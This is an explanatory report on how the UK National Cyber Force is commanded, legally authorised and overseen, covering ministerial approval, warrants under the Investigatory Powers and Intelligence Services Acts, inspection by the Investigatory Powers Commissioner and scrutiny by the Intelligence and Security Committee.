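# Oversight and accountability of the UK National Cyber Force

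## What is the National Cyber Force, and who is in charge of it?

The National Cyber Force (NCF) is the joint civilian and military unit that conducts the United Kingdom's offensive cyber operations. Its staff come from GCHQ, the signals intelligence and cyber agency; the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6); the Ministry of Defence; and the ministry's research agency, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). The government announced the force in November 2020. Its headquarters are at Samlesbury, Lancashire. The commander reports to one superior in intelligence and another in the armed forces, and two cabinet ministers answer for what the force does.

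### What the force does

An offensive cyber operation uses computer networks to disrupt, degrade or influence a target. *National Cyber Force Transforms country's cyber capabilities to protect UK*, the UK government's announcement of the force, gives the example of interfering with a terrorist's mobile phone so that they cannot reach their contacts. A spy with the same access would leave the phone working and read the messages. Defence, which means keeping hostile actors out of phones and networks in Britain, is the job of the National Cyber Security Centre, a part of GCHQ that is separate from the NCF.

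In practice, spying and disruption are harder to separate. To silence a phone at the right moment, operators need to know whose it is, how it works and when the owner will want to use it. *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023), the National Cyber Force's main public account of itself, describes technical reconnaissance before and during an operation. It also describes covertly collecting data on a hostile actor and then letting that person see how much Britain knows, in which case the intelligence itself is the means of disruption.

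There are fewer real examples than hypothetical ones, and the best known began before the NCF existed. In 2016 the then Defence Secretary confirmed that Britain was conducting cyber operations against Islamic State (Daesh), and in 2018 the head of GCHQ said they had degraded the group's propaganda networks. General Sir Patrick Sanders, then head of the military's Strategic Command, later described a campaign fought alongside Iraqi forces. Forces News reported that British operators attacked the group's servers and disrupted its communications with its fighters while troops and aircraft put physical pressure on it.

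The National Cyber Force's *About us* page currently lists tasks ranging from protecting military deployments and disrupting terrorist groups to countering state disinformation and removing child sexual abuse material from public parts of the internet. The force does not confirm individual operations, arguing that ambiguity makes them more effective because a target may never realise that a fault was deliberate.

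General Sir Rob Magowan, who runs the joint military command responsible for defence cyber capabilities, was slightly more specific in November 2026. Newsweek's *The secret cyber attack war is coming into the open* presented his interview with Sky News as confirmation that Britain was carrying out offensive operations against Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. His quoted remarks were more limited: he answered "Absolutely" when asked whether the NCF was conducting offensive operations, and he named the four states as threats that should expect to face consequences for their own cyber operations. It is reasonable to infer that Britain operates against all four, but the remarks identify no particular operation.

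### Origins, partners and headquarters

The NCF says it inherited more than two decades of experience in cyber operations. Its immediate predecessor was the National Offensive Cyber Programme, under which GCHQ and Strategic Command already worked together. When the NCF was formed in 2020, staff from its partner bodies, including MI6 and Dstl, came under a single commander for the first time.

One reason for the change was that government needed a view across agencies and departments on who should conduct offensive operations, Andrew Dwyer told a committee of MPs and peers in the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2025). Dwyer, a lecturer at Royal Holloway who leads a research network called the Offensive Cyber Working Group, said a central force made it easier to stop these bodies from getting in each other's way.

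The partners contribute different things, and they divide evenly between two ministers.

| Partner | What it brings | Responsible minister |
|---|---|---|
| GCHQ | Global intelligence | Foreign Secretary |
| MI6 | Recruiting and running agents, clandestine technology | Foreign Secretary |
| Ministry of Defence | Operational planning and expertise | Defence Secretary |
| Dstl | Science and technology | Defence Secretary |

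The workforce is also split roughly equally between Defence and the intelligence community, according to the junior minister Luke Pollard, who declined to give staff numbers in a written answer to Parliament (Ministry of Defence, *National Cyber Force*, 2025). Dwyer told the joint committee that the force's announced aim was to reach 3,000 people, a small number for such a wide remit, given that it includes administrators and tool developers.

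The government chose Samlesbury as the force's permanent base in 2021, and in 2023 it expected the headquarters to open in 2025. *King Charles opens new HQ for National Cyber Force* (Martin, 2026), published by the news site The Record, reports that the King opened the building, Ribble House, on 16 November 2026, when staff were already working there. The force also uses other sites around the country. The government has committed £5 billion to the force through 2030.

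### Two lines of responsibility

The NCF commander reports jointly to the Director of GCHQ, Anne Keast-Butler, and to Magowan at the Cyber and Specialist Operations Command, which was called Strategic Command until September 2025. Those two report to different departments.

The intelligence line goes to the Foreign Secretary, who in November 2026 was Ed Miliband. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 places GCHQ under the authority of a Secretary of State, in practice the Foreign Secretary. The military line goes to the Defence Secretary, at that date Wes Streeting, because Magowan's command is part of the Ministry of Defence.

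The National Cyber Force states in its 2023 paper that the two ministers are jointly accountable for its activities, but it does not specify which minister decides what. Official sources give part of the answer when an operation is traced from the first request.

The National Security Council, a committee of senior ministers chaired by the Prime Minister, sits above both departments and sets the force's priorities. Officials from across government then turn these priorities into requirements for the force, and ministers endorse the national-level requirements that each operation must connect to. The NCF's description doesn't give either department priority over the other in using the force.

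The Defence Cyber and Electromagnetic Force, a newer body within Magowan's command, coordinates the armed forces' requests for offensive cyber operations. When an MP asked whether it would be distinct from the NCF, Pollard, answering for the Ministry of Defence (2025), said that it would be, and that it would not affect the NCF's authorities or the way the NCF conducts operations. He added that the new body would "cohere and oversee cyber operations for Defence".

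Those assurances are hard to reconcile, since a body that oversees operations would normally have some say in how they run. Most likely, the new body gathers and prioritises what the armed forces want, and the NCF decides how to deliver it. The new body's rank is consistent with this. Al Carns, another junior minister, told Parliament that the Defence Cyber and Electromagnetic Force would be a two-star organisation (Ministry of Defence, 2025), level with the NCF and below the four-star command that contains it.

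In law, the NCF's intelligence side carries more weight than its military side. Every NCF operation must fall within GCHQ's statutory functions, even if military officers request and plan it to support troops, and the permissions it needs come under the Acts that govern covert powers. GCHQ's purposes include national security, which leaves plenty of room for military work.

The NCF refers to several approval stages before an operation goes ahead, with clear responsibility for sign-off at each, but does not name who signs. Dwyer, an outside academic, told the joint committee that either the Foreign Secretary or the Defence Secretary can authorise operations, because of the force's dual nature. This testimony is informed, but the NCF's own publications neither confirm nor contradict it. They leave open whether one minister can approve an operation without the other's agreement, what kind of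 operation goes to which minister, and whose decision stands if they disagree.

A third minister, the Home Secretary, can also be involved, because the NCF supports the National Crime Agency, which leads the fight against organised crime and falls under the Home Secretary. Dwyer described the result as "very different parallel lines" and said it was unclear how anyone coordinated them. He was also unsure where the NCF stood in relation to the National Security Adviser and the government's cyber advisory board, now that a ministerial subcommittee on cyber no longer existed in its old form.

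Some of this vagueness may be because the NCF is still young. Tim Stevens of King's College London, who gave evidence alongside Dwyer, thought the integrated structure made sense and had no complaint about the force itself. But he said it was still unclear where the NCF sees itself within British defence and security, a question he and his colleagues had raised four years earlier in *The National Cyber Force that Britain Needs?* (2021).

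### The commanders

The commander of the National Cyber Force is either a two-star military officer or a civil servant of the equivalent senior grade, according to the Ministry of Defence's written answer *National Cyber Force* (2025).

So far the force has had one commander from GCHQ and one from the armed forces. James Babbage, the first, had spent nearly 30 years at GCHQ. Air Vice-Marshal Tim Neal-Hopes replaced him in October 2023, and the UK government's *New Commander of the National Cyber Force appointed* introduced Neal-Hopes as the first member of the armed forces to hold the post. But Neal-Hopes had also worked in intelligence. He had been Strategic Command's director for cyber, intelligence and information integration, and his superior there placed that work "at the heart of Defence Intelligence", the Ministry of Defence's own intelligence organisation.

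A third commander took over in September 2026. *UK appoints new commander of National Cyber Force* (Martin, 2026) first reported the change, citing unnamed sources. A GCHQ spokesperson confirmed that Neal-Hopes had completed his tenure and that a successor was in post, but did not name the successor. Officials had still not named the new commander when the King opened Ribble House on 16 November. On 22 November, the NCF's website named both of the commander's superiors but referred to the commander only by title.

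The delay in naming the current commander has a precedent. Officials did not acknowledge Babbage's identity until early 2023, more than two years after the government announced the force, although they named Neal-Hopes in the month he started. Martin attributed the current silence to routine security considerations. Two appointments are too few to establish that the post rotates between the partners, and for now the public cannot tell which partner the current commander came from.

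### The overseers

Three bodies outside the chain of command matter most for what follows.

The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) is a statutory committee of nine MPs and peers that examines the UK intelligence community and sees classified material. It mainly oversees the three intelligence agencies: GCHQ, MI6 and the domestic security service, MI5. Its Memorandum of Understanding with the Prime Minister lists the other bodies it oversees, including Defence Intelligence.

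The Investigatory Powers Commissioner (IPC) is the senior judge who oversees the use of covert powers, with an office of inspectors known as IPCO. The NCF describes the Commissioner's role as reviewing various statutory powers used in cyber operations, which is narrower than a general brief to inspect everything the force does.

The Commons Defence Committee is a cross-party group of backbench MPs that examines the spending, administration and policy of the Ministry of Defence. It works under the standing orders of the House of Commons and, unlike the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), has no statutory right to see secret intelligence.

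When the NCF described its oversight in 2023, it named the ISC, the Commissioner and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about covert powers. It did not mention the Defence Committee, although about half of the NCF's staff come from Defence and the Defence Secretary is one of the two ministers accountable for the force.

The National Cyber Force answers to two departments, but its overseers' powers were designed for either intelligence or defence. The ISC exists to examine intelligence bodies and the Defence Committee to examine the Ministry of Defence, while the Commissioner oversees particular legal powers wherever officials use them. A single operation can involve GCHQ's access, a military planner and a request from a commander in the field, and none of these overseers has a remit built to cover the whole operation.

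## Who must approve an operation, and does a judge check it?

Ministers approve the NCF's operations. Whether a judge must also approve one beforehand depends mainly on its purpose. Hacking a computer from Britain to obtain information requires a minister's decision and a judge's approval. If the aim is only to stop a computer abroad from working, a minister's signature is enough, although inspectors working for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner (IPC) can examine the case later.

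### The legal routes

Interfering with somebody else's computer is normally a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, so officials who do it for the state need legal authority that removes their liability. The National Cyber Force gets this authority from warrants and authorisations under several Acts.

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 governs equipment interference, the legal term for hacking a device to obtain communications or other information from it. An intelligence service needs a warrant if the hacking would otherwise be a computer misuse offence and has a connection with the British Islands (the UK, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man). The officers' location alone can establish that connection. The *Equipment Interference Code of Practice* (2025), the official guidance on these warrants, gives the example of officers in the UK who install software on a device abroad to report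 on its user.

These warrants are subject to a "double lock". A Secretary of State personally decides whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must then approve the decision. The commissioner applies the principles of judicial review, checking whether the minister's conclusion was lawful and properly reasoned rather than making the decision afresh. In an urgent case, the minister can issue the warrant first, and the commissioner then has three working days to approve or refuse it.

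The judge's approval can be broad, because intelligence services can also obtain bulk warrants, which are aimed mainly at information about people overseas and need not name each target. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2019* (2020) recorded that GCHQ carried out a large proportion of its equipment interference under bulk warrants. GCHQ staff approved the individual activities, and inspectors checked those approvals afterwards. A judge may therefore have approved a programme of hacking without considering a particular device.

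The Intelligence Services Act 1994 has no double lock. Section 5 lets a Secretary of State issue warrants for interference with property without a judge's approval. In its report on 2018, IPCO said that GCHQ would continue to use section 5 for operations in the UK that were not intended to obtain data.

A section 7 authorisation removes criminal and civil liability in the UK for things that MI6 or GCHQ need to do abroad. It lasts six months, and a Secretary of State can renew it. It can cover a single act, a described class of acts or everything done in the course of a specified operation. In an urgent case, a senior official can sign the authorisation with the Secretary of State's express permission, but it then expires after five working days unless the Secretary of State renews it.

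Section 7 can cover operations the NCF runs from Lancashire because, since 2001, an act done in Britain against apparatus abroad has counted as an act done abroad. The 1994 Act also defines GCHQ to include any armed forces unit that a Secretary of State requires to assist it. This is probably how the NCF's military staff come under GCHQ's authorisations, though the NCF's 2023 paper doesn't state this explicitly. Both Acts refer only to "the Secretary of State", which in law means any minister with that title. This is consistent with Dwyer's evidence that either of the NCF's two ministers can authorise operations.

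The armed forces usually fight under a different authority, the royal prerogative, which lets ministers exercise certain powers for the Crown without an Act of Parliament. A pilot, for example, does not need a warrant to bomb a server. The law of armed conflict limits what the forces may attack, and combatant immunity protects them from prosecution for lawful acts of war. Under the *Equipment Interference Code of Practice*, Defence Intelligence seeks a warrant for hacking with a British connection if the hacking might otherwise be an offence and there is no clear defence, such as combatant immunity.

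The National Cyber Force does not mention the royal prerogative in its public account. It says the law of armed conflict is "also relevant" during armed conflict. Since every NCF operation must fit GCHQ's functions, the law of armed conflict probably adds to the statutory permissions rather than replacing them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the force ever acts on the prerogative alone.

### Necessity and proportionality

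Each route has its own test.

| Route | What the decision-maker must find | Who approves beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment interference warrant | Necessary for national security, for preventing or detecting serious crime, or for economic well-being where it bears on national security; proportionate to the aim | Secretary of State, then Judicial Commissioner |
| Section 5 warrant | Necessary to help an agency carry out its functions; proportionate to the aim, after considering other means | Secretary of State |
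| Section 7 authorisation | Necessary for a function of MI6 or GCHQ; arrangements in place to keep the acts and their likely consequences reasonable | Secretary of State |
| Military operation in armed conflict | Aimed at a military objective; expected civilian harm not excessive compared with the military advantage | Ministers and commanders |

Section 7 does not use the word "proportionate". The minister must instead be satisfied that arrangements exist to keep whatever is done reasonable, so the minister is judging the agency's controls as much as any one act. The difference may be small in practice, since the NCF describes its operations as proportionate and says it takes legal advice before approving them.

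The detailed official guidance on proportionality covers warrants for obtaining information and deals mostly with privacy. Under the *Equipment Interference Code of Practice*, the minister weighs the intrusion, or the interference with property, against the need for it. Hacking is never proportionate if officers could reasonably get the same material by less intrusive means. The minister must also consider the public interest in secure telecommunications.

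Disabling a server could also affect others who rely on it, cause damage that spreads, or provoke retaliation. The National Cyber Force says that its planners consider escalation and weigh the risks against the intended outcome, but it does not generally acknowledge operations, so nobody outside can see how it decides close cases. It also concedes that it is hard to measure how far a technical failure has hindered an adversary, so its planners are often unsure of the benefit.

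### Disruption without a judge's prior approval

Before the 2016 Act, GCHQ did much of its hacking abroad under section 7. By 2019 most of that work had moved to the newer warrants. IPCO reported that GCHQ now relied on section 7 for operations that "do not acquire communications, equipment data or other relevant information".

IPCO did not describe those operations, and 2019 was the year before the NCF was formed. But if GCHQ interferes with a foreign computer without taking data from it, it is most likely trying to affect how the computer or its user behaves, which is what an offensive cyber operation does. So a purely disruptive operation abroad can go ahead without a judge's prior approval.

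Later law has kept this arrangement. Under the 2025 code, officers can obtain an equipment interference warrant only for the purpose of acquiring communications or other information. In the code's example, officers need a warrant to enter a CCTV system and copy its footage, but not to disable a camera, even if they unavoidably acquire some stored footage in the process. The NCF therefore could not choose to put a purely disruptive operation through the double lock. Parliament amended the 2016 Act in 2024, but section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994, as it stood in June 2026, still required only the Secretary of State's signature.

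The code's justification is that acquiring people's information calls for tailored safeguards, and that existing law protects people adequately when officers interfere with equipment for another reason. This is coherent as privacy law, but it is a weaker reason to require less prior scrutiny for destroying a computer than for copying its contents. An innocent business that depended on the computer might well rather have its data copied than lose the machine.

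### A hypothetical server

Suppose a criminal group uses a rented server abroad to run a ransomware business, locking victims' files and demanding payment. NCF operators in Lancashire want to break into the server. The rules applied to this example are the current ones.

The operators begin by copying the group's files to find out who its members are. They are working in Britain to obtain information, so they need an equipment interference warrant unless a bulk warrant already covers the work. A Secretary of State signs the warrant and a Judicial Commissioner approves it. IPCO's inspectors can later check how the operators used it. If the whole operation took place abroad and had no other British connection, a section 7 authorisation would be enough.

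A week later the operators disable the server to stop the group collecting its ransoms, without seeking any more data. This step needs a section 7 authorisation from a Secretary of State but, unlike the copying, doesn't need a judge's approval. Inspectors can review it afterwards. If the Secretary of State had already authorised a class of similar acts, they might never have considered this server.

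If the server also carried orders to a militia fighting British troops, the NCF might instead disable it as part of the military campaign. By the force's account, it would still need authority under GCHQ's functions, so a Secretary of State would again have to authorise the operation under section 7, and inspectors could again review the decision. Military lawyers would also have to decide whether the server was a lawful target and whether the harm to its civilian users would be excessive.

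If a military unit outside the NCF acted on the prerogative alone, approval would go up the chain of command towards the Defence Secretary, with no warrant. The Commissioner's power to review the operation would also be much less certain.

### How far the Commissioner's remit reaches

Section 229 of the 2016 Act requires the Commissioner to keep equipment interference under review through audit, inspection and investigation. The Commissioner must review the Secretary of State's decisions under sections 5 to 7 of the 1994 Act in the same way. For disruptive operations, the duty therefore covers the Secretary of State's decision but does not expressly extend to everything the operators do afterwards.

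In practice the inspectors look further. In 2019 IPCO reviewed GCHQ's casework and internal approvals under section 7, found no concerns about its technical operations and said it was highly confident that GCHQ was using the power appropriately. The year before, IPCO had found that GCHQ's section 5 applications were unclear about planned operations, recorded the likely intrusion on bystanders poorly and sometimes failed to identify the exact equipment GCHQ meant to target. These criticisms concerned operations in Britain, but they suggest that inspectors read the technical detail.

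The Commissioner also reviews how GCHQ decides whether to disclose a newly discovered software flaw so the manufacturer can fix it, or keep it secret for operational use. IPCO did this by agreement in 2019, when it questioned how far GCHQ was assessing the combined risk of all the flaws it kept secret. The review became a statutory duty in December 2022.

Under section 230 of the Act, the Commissioner reviews the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence only if the Prime Minister directs it, and only "so far as engaging in intelligence activities". That phrase covers reconnaissance of an enemy network but may not cover an attack on it. The limit matters less for the NCF, because the section 7 authorisations it needs bring its operations under section 229. It would matter a good deal for a military cyber operation that had no such authorisation.

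The Prime Minister could close part of that gap without new legislation. Section 230 also lets the Prime Minister direct the Commissioner to review any aspect of an intelligence service's functions, not only its intelligence activities, and this would include GCHQ's role in the NCF. The Commissioner or the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) can ask for a direction. The Prime Minister must publish any direction unless publication would harm national security or certain other interests, so an unpublished one could already exist.

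Oversight can also be non-statutory. In 2019 IPCO described overseeing the Ministry of Defence's agent-running and surveillance overseas on this basis, but it did not list offensive cyber operations.

Under section 229, Judicial Commissioners must not jeopardise the success of an intelligence operation or unduly impede the effectiveness of the armed forces. These restrictions do not apply when a Commissioner is deciding whether to approve a warrant, but they do apply to reviews after the event, which are the only judicial check on a section 7 authorisation.

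### What the inspectors report

The NCF is hard to find in the Commissioner's published work. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) does not name it in the introduction, the list of key issues or the discussion of the 1994 Act. IPCO may still have inspected the force. It made 36 inspection visits to the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence in 2024, and the NCF's authorisations probably appear in GCHQ's records.

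Sir Brian Leveson, the Commissioner, told the Prime Minister that he had sent no separate letter about sensitive matters that year because the public report covered everything. Any serious problem his inspectors found at the NCF should therefore appear in that report in some form, though perhaps not under the force's name.

Changes to the format of IPCO's annual reports have made such findings harder to trace. GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence used to have a chapter each. The 2023 edition put them in a single chapter with MI5 and MI6, and the 2024 edition was arranged by theme instead of by organisation. Leveson said the old structure was repetitive and denied that there had been "any dilution in our authorisation practices or inspection methodology". He may be right about the inspections, but the public has lost some detail, because the 2019 chapter on GCHQ explained what the agency used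 section 7 for and the 2024 discussion of the same Act does not. Parliament has also given IPCO an absolute exemption from freedom of information requests, although Leveson says he still intends to be as open as security allows.

Budget cuts are a more direct threat to inspection. The Home Secretary allocated IPCO £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4% less than the year before. In October 2024 Leveson cut the number of Judicial Commissioners from 15 to 13 and their commitment from 90 days a year each to 80, reducing the total from 1,350 days to 1,040. He said authorisations would not suffer, but IPCO warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections. An inspection may be the only independent check on a disruptive operation abroad.

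### Whether inspectors get what they need

In November 2023, inspectors at the Foreign Office noticed that some applications for section 7 authorisations cited documents they had not seen. The inspectors asked for the documents, but officials refused. On 3 July 2024 the Foreign Secretary, Lord Cameron, upheld the refusal, arguing that the documents were outside the Commissioner's remit and that a summary of the Foreign Secretary's conclusions was enough. In the report's list of key issues, the refusal is dated 2023. According to IPCO, no public authority had previously refused the Commissioner a document.

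Leveson reviewed the matter himself, concluded that Cameron was wrong and used his power to compel disclosure to formally demand the documents from the next Foreign Secretary. They arrived in September 2024, about ten months after the inspection. IPCO has not said what they contained or whether any of them concerned the NCF, but they supported the same kind of authorisation that a disruptive operation abroad requires. Leveson was able to obtain them because the applications mentioned them, and an inspector is much less likely to ask for a document that no application cites.

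The case of Agent X, an MI5 informant, shows the same dependence on candour. MI5 gave false evidence to the High Court and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal about whether it had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying his role. Although the case did not concern the NCF, it shows that an agency can mislead judges even when they have access to the secret material it supplies.

A newer problem is deciding when the use of artificial intelligence falls within the Commissioner's remit. In 2024 IPCO defined its "Scope of Interest in AI" and drew up a framework that inspectors now use to identify relevant cases. It also disputed a suggestion in draft guidance that using personal data to build machine learning models tends to indicate a low expectation of privacy, pointing out that building some models would indicate the reverse. The framework applies to the use of investigatory powers.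 If the NCF used AI to choose when to disable a server, inspectors would most likely find out through the section 7 authorisation.

### The Investigatory Powers Tribunal

Anyone who believes a public authority has used covert techniques against them unlawfully can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a specialist court that can require the Commissioner to help it. Most of the NCF's targets have little practical chance of using this right.

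The main obstacle to a legal challenge is that a target may not realise there was an operation and may instead blame, for example, a faulty hard drive. Even someone who suspects Britain might learn little by complaining, because the Tribunal can simply tell an unsuccessful complainant that it has not found in their favour, without revealing whether anything happened.

A valid section 7 authorisation also removes liability under UK law, so the complainant would have to challenge the authorisation itself, probably without seeing it. It is unclear whether human rights law would help people abroad. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v United Kingdom* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that two people living outside Britain could complain about the interception of their communications because the interference with their privacy took place in Britain. That reasoning might help the owner of a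 server that operators in Lancashire had disabled, but the case was about privacy and the court did not decide whether the reasoning covers such operations.

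## What can Parliament find out?

The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) can learn a good deal about the NCF in private, including what it spends and, if ministers agree, what it is doing now. The Prime Minister makes the final decision on how much of this the committee can publish. Other MPs and peers can question ministers and experts, but they have no routine access to secret material and cannot work out the force's budget from published figures.

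### A remit extended by letter

The Foreign and Defence Secretaries added the NCF to the remit of the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) by letter in April 2020, according to a footnote in the committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025). The government announced the force seven months later. The committee's Memorandum of Understanding with the Prime Minister dates from 2013, and its text was unchanged at the end of 2025.

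No committee existed in April 2020 to agree an amendment. The previous one had ended when Parliament was dissolved in November 2019, and the next did not sit until July 2020. This may be why ministers used a letter, although it doesn't explain why the MoU stayed the same afterwards.

The difference between a letter and an MoU could matter in a dispute. Under section 2 of the Justice and Security Act 2013, the ISC may examine the spending, administration, policy and operations of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. It may examine the government's other intelligence and security activities if an MoU sets them out. The Prime Minister and the committee must agree any MoU, and the committee must publish it and lay it before Parliament. A letter from two ministers other than the Prime Minister does not obviously meet those conditions.

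The ISC's authority is clearest over the NCF's intelligence side. The Act names GCHQ and MI6, and every NCF operation must fall within GCHQ's functions, so the committee can probably examine most of the force's work without relying on the letter. It has a weaker basis for questioning Dstl's scientists or the military planners under Magowan, because Defence Intelligence is the only Ministry of Defence organisation among the seven that the MoU lists.

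In practice, ministers seem to accept the Intelligence and Security Committee's role. The committee lists the NCF on its website as one of eight bodies it oversees, and it receives regular reports about the force.

### Can Defence Intelligence answer for the force?

Those reports come from GCHQ and Defence Intelligence, which each cover the NCF in their quarterly returns to the committee. GCHQ is an obvious choice because its director is one of the NCF commander's two superiors. The other is Magowan, not the Chief of Defence Intelligence, which makes Defence Intelligence a less obvious choice.

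The ISC does not explain how Defence Intelligence collects its information about the force. Neal-Hopes's previous job suggests that Defence Intelligence and the force work closely together. Defence Intelligence can probably describe the intelligence it supplies and pass on what Magowan's command tells it. But its chief would be poorly placed to defend a decision to launch a military cyber operation, because other people make that decision.

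The committee could question those people directly. Its list of witnesses for April 2023 to March 2025 includes two directors of GCHQ, the Chief of Defence Intelligence and the then Foreign Secretary, James Cleverly. It does not include a Defence Secretary, the head of Strategic Command or the NCF's commander, although unnamed "other officials" from GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence also gave evidence. On the public record, the ISC heard from only one of the two ministers accountable for the NCF in those two years. The committee was taking evidence on Iran and on the agencies' use of cloud computing at the time, so he may not have discussed the force.

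The annexes to the committee's report have an entry for each of the seven organisations but none for the NCF. GCHQ's entry for 2023/24 mentions that the force took part in a Cabinet Office exercise to prepare for cyber incidents around the 2024 general election. Defence Intelligence's entries for 2022/23 and 2023/24 do not mention the force.

### Operations and the ministerial veto

The ISC's power to obtain information depends on whether it is asking about the NCF in general or about a particular operation.

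| What the ISC wants to examine | What it can obtain |
|---|---|
| Policy, administration or spending | It can require the information |
| A finished operation | It can require the information if it and the Prime Minister both accept that the matter is no longer part of an ongoing operation and is of significant national interest |
| An operation the Prime Minister has asked it to consider | It can require the information |
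| Any other operation, including a current one | It can consider whatever the government volunteers |

Even where the ISC can require information, a Secretary of State can refuse to disclose it. Before 2013 the heads of the agencies held this veto, according to the official notes to the *Justice and Security Act 2013*. A minister can refuse if the information is "sensitive" and national security requires the government to keep it from the committee. The Act's definition of sensitive information includes operational methods and details of any past, present or planned operation, so almost everything about an NCF operation would qualify. The committee is therefore protected mainly by the second condition, because the minister has to believe that national security requires withholding the information even from nine MPs and peers who routinely read secret documents.

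Information from a foreign government also counts as sensitive if that government does not consent to its disclosure. This could affect the NCF more than most bodies. Dwyer told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that Britain and the United States have an agreement on collective activity around operations.

In July 2025 the Intelligence and Security Committee publicly corrected Sir Ben Wallace after he discussed its remit on the radio. Wallace had been Defence Secretary when the letter about the NCF was sent to the committee. The committee stated that Defence Intelligence answers to it by law and not voluntarily. It also denied that current operations were off limits. Although it has no right to demand information about them, it had examined them with ministers' agreement "on numerous occasions". It did not identify the operations, so outsiders cannot tell whether any involved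 the NCF.

Under the rules, the ISC probably could not examine the ransomware server case described earlier. While NCF operators were still working on it, the committee could look at the case only if the government offered it. Afterwards, the Prime Minister would have to agree that the case was of significant national interest, and an attack on one rented server might not qualify. If the attack belonged to a campaign lasting several years, ministers could also argue that the operation was still going on. The Commissioner's inspectors are better placed to check individual cases like this, while the ISC is better suited to examining whether the whole campaign is wise, effective and worth the money.

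The committee needs candid answers from the government. The Institute for Government, a think tank, notes that the committee has unparalleled access to highly sensitive information but relies on the government to supply it.

### What reaches the public

The ISC sends each report to the Prime Minister before publication. Officials first check the facts and may ask for redactions on the Prime Minister's behalf. If the committee rejects a request and the organisation concerned still expects serious damage to national security, its head must appear before the committee to argue the case. The Prime Minister makes the final decision, but must consult the committee before requiring it to leave out anything that would prejudice the work of the bodies it oversees.

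The ISC marks each cut with asterisks and must state whether it has left anything out because the Prime Minister insisted. It can put the excluded material in a separate report to the Prime Minister, which other MPs do not see.

Redactions can hide whether a disclosure concerns the NCF. For example, the committee disclosed that GCHQ was expanding its capacity to hack computers for information because of new demands from two sources, but both names are redacted in the published report. The NCF may or may not be one of them.

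Publication can also be slow. The ISC finished its report on Iran in November 2023 and published it in July 2025. That period included a general election and more than six months without a committee. Its report on international intelligence partnerships took over two years to publish. At that pace, a report on an NCF campaign might appear after the ministers who approved the campaign had left office.

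### Staff, independence and the dispute over the MoU

For much of the NCF's existence, the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) has been short of staff to read the reports it receives. In 2013 the government gave the ISC's office 15.1 full-time posts and a budget of £1.84 million. By 2024/25 the Cabinet Office had cut this to 9 posts and £1.425 million, and its first allocation for 2025/26 was £1.363 million. Meanwhile, the organisations the ISC oversees were spending £3 billion a year more than in 2014. The ISC listed the NCF among the additions to its workload.

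The committee also struggled to fill its existing posts, and its staffing fell to the lowest level in more than 20 years. It concluded that shortages of staff and money, together with the problems over its independence and remit, had at times left it unable to perform its statutory functions. It did not say whether this had affected its oversight of the NCF.

The Cabinet Office employs the ISC's staff and sets its budget, even though the committee oversees two parts of the Cabinet Office. The 2013 Act allows ministers to provide money and staff but sets no minimum. In May 2025 the ISC's chair, Lord Beamish, accused the government of having "comprehensively dismantled" the safeguards for the committee's independence, as The Record reported in *British intelligence facing 'oversight crisis' from government interference*.

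Relations then improved. The ISC had asked for 15 temporary posts on top of its original 15.1. The then Deputy Prime Minister agreed shortly before the 2024 election, but officials did not act until 13 May 2025, when they confirmed the extra posts in writing. The committee met the Prime Minister on 14 July, for the first time since December 2014, and was recruiting by December, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025). If it filled every post, it would have about twice the staff it was meant to have in 2013.

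In April 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that the department had agreed to the increase in money and staff the ISC wanted (Jarvis (2026), *Intelligence and Security Committee*). He did not give numbers or say how many people had started work. The government had also not settled who should run the ISC's office. The committee voted unanimously in March 2024 for an independent office, which would probably require a change to the 2013 Act. Jarvis said officials were still working with the committee to find the best model.

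Work other than intelligence oversight takes up some of the committee's new capacity. In February 2026 the Commons used a humble address, a formal demand for government papers, to obtain documents about Lord Mandelson, the former ambassador to Washington. The ISC considers the redactions the government wants on grounds of national security or international relations. In May another minister, Nick Thomas-Symonds, would not say whether the committee's extra money covered legal advice from outside government on this work (Thomas-Symonds (2026), *Intelligence and Security Committee*). On 5 November Catherine Little (2026), the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, warned Lord Beamish in a letter that more of the documents might need to go to the committee before Christmas. The department seeking the redactions therefore still had a large influence over the resources of the committee reviewing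 them.

The MoU was also unresolved in the spring. When Parliament debated the 2013 Act, the government promised that the ISC would oversee "substantively all" of its intelligence and security activities, and a minister said the MoU was flexible enough to keep up with reorganisations. The committee complains that successive governments have since spread national security work across other departments without adding the new teams to the list in the MoU. It maintains that its remit already covers all such work, whether or not it is listed there.

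The government's promise supports the committee's position, but the Act does not, because section 2 limits the committee's wider remit to activities set out in an MoU. The NCF is still better placed than most of the teams missing from the MoU, because ministers have at least said in writing that the remit includes it. Jarvis confirmed in April 2026 that the Cabinet Office was reviewing the MoU and that the Prime Minister and the ISC would both have to agree any changes. Adding the NCF by name would remove the doubt about whether the remit covers its military side.

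### Committees without routine access to secrets

The Commons Defence Committee could ask the Ministry of Defence what it spends on the NCF and what the armed forces get in return. But the Intelligence and Security Committee says Commons select committees lack the secure computers, storage and vetted staff needed to handle classified material routinely. Ministers can therefore decline to answer in public without having to answer in private. Pollard refused to tell MPs how many people work for the force, which suggests ministers might refuse these questions too.

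The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy has a broader remit. Its members, appointed by both Houses, examine the government's national security strategy, and it can call witnesses and require documents. Some members know intelligence work well, including Derek Twigg, who also sits on the ISC, and Lord Sedwill, a former National Security Adviser. But ISC members must not pass on what they learn in private to anyone they think might publish it, so Twigg cannot simply share it with his colleagues on the joint committee.

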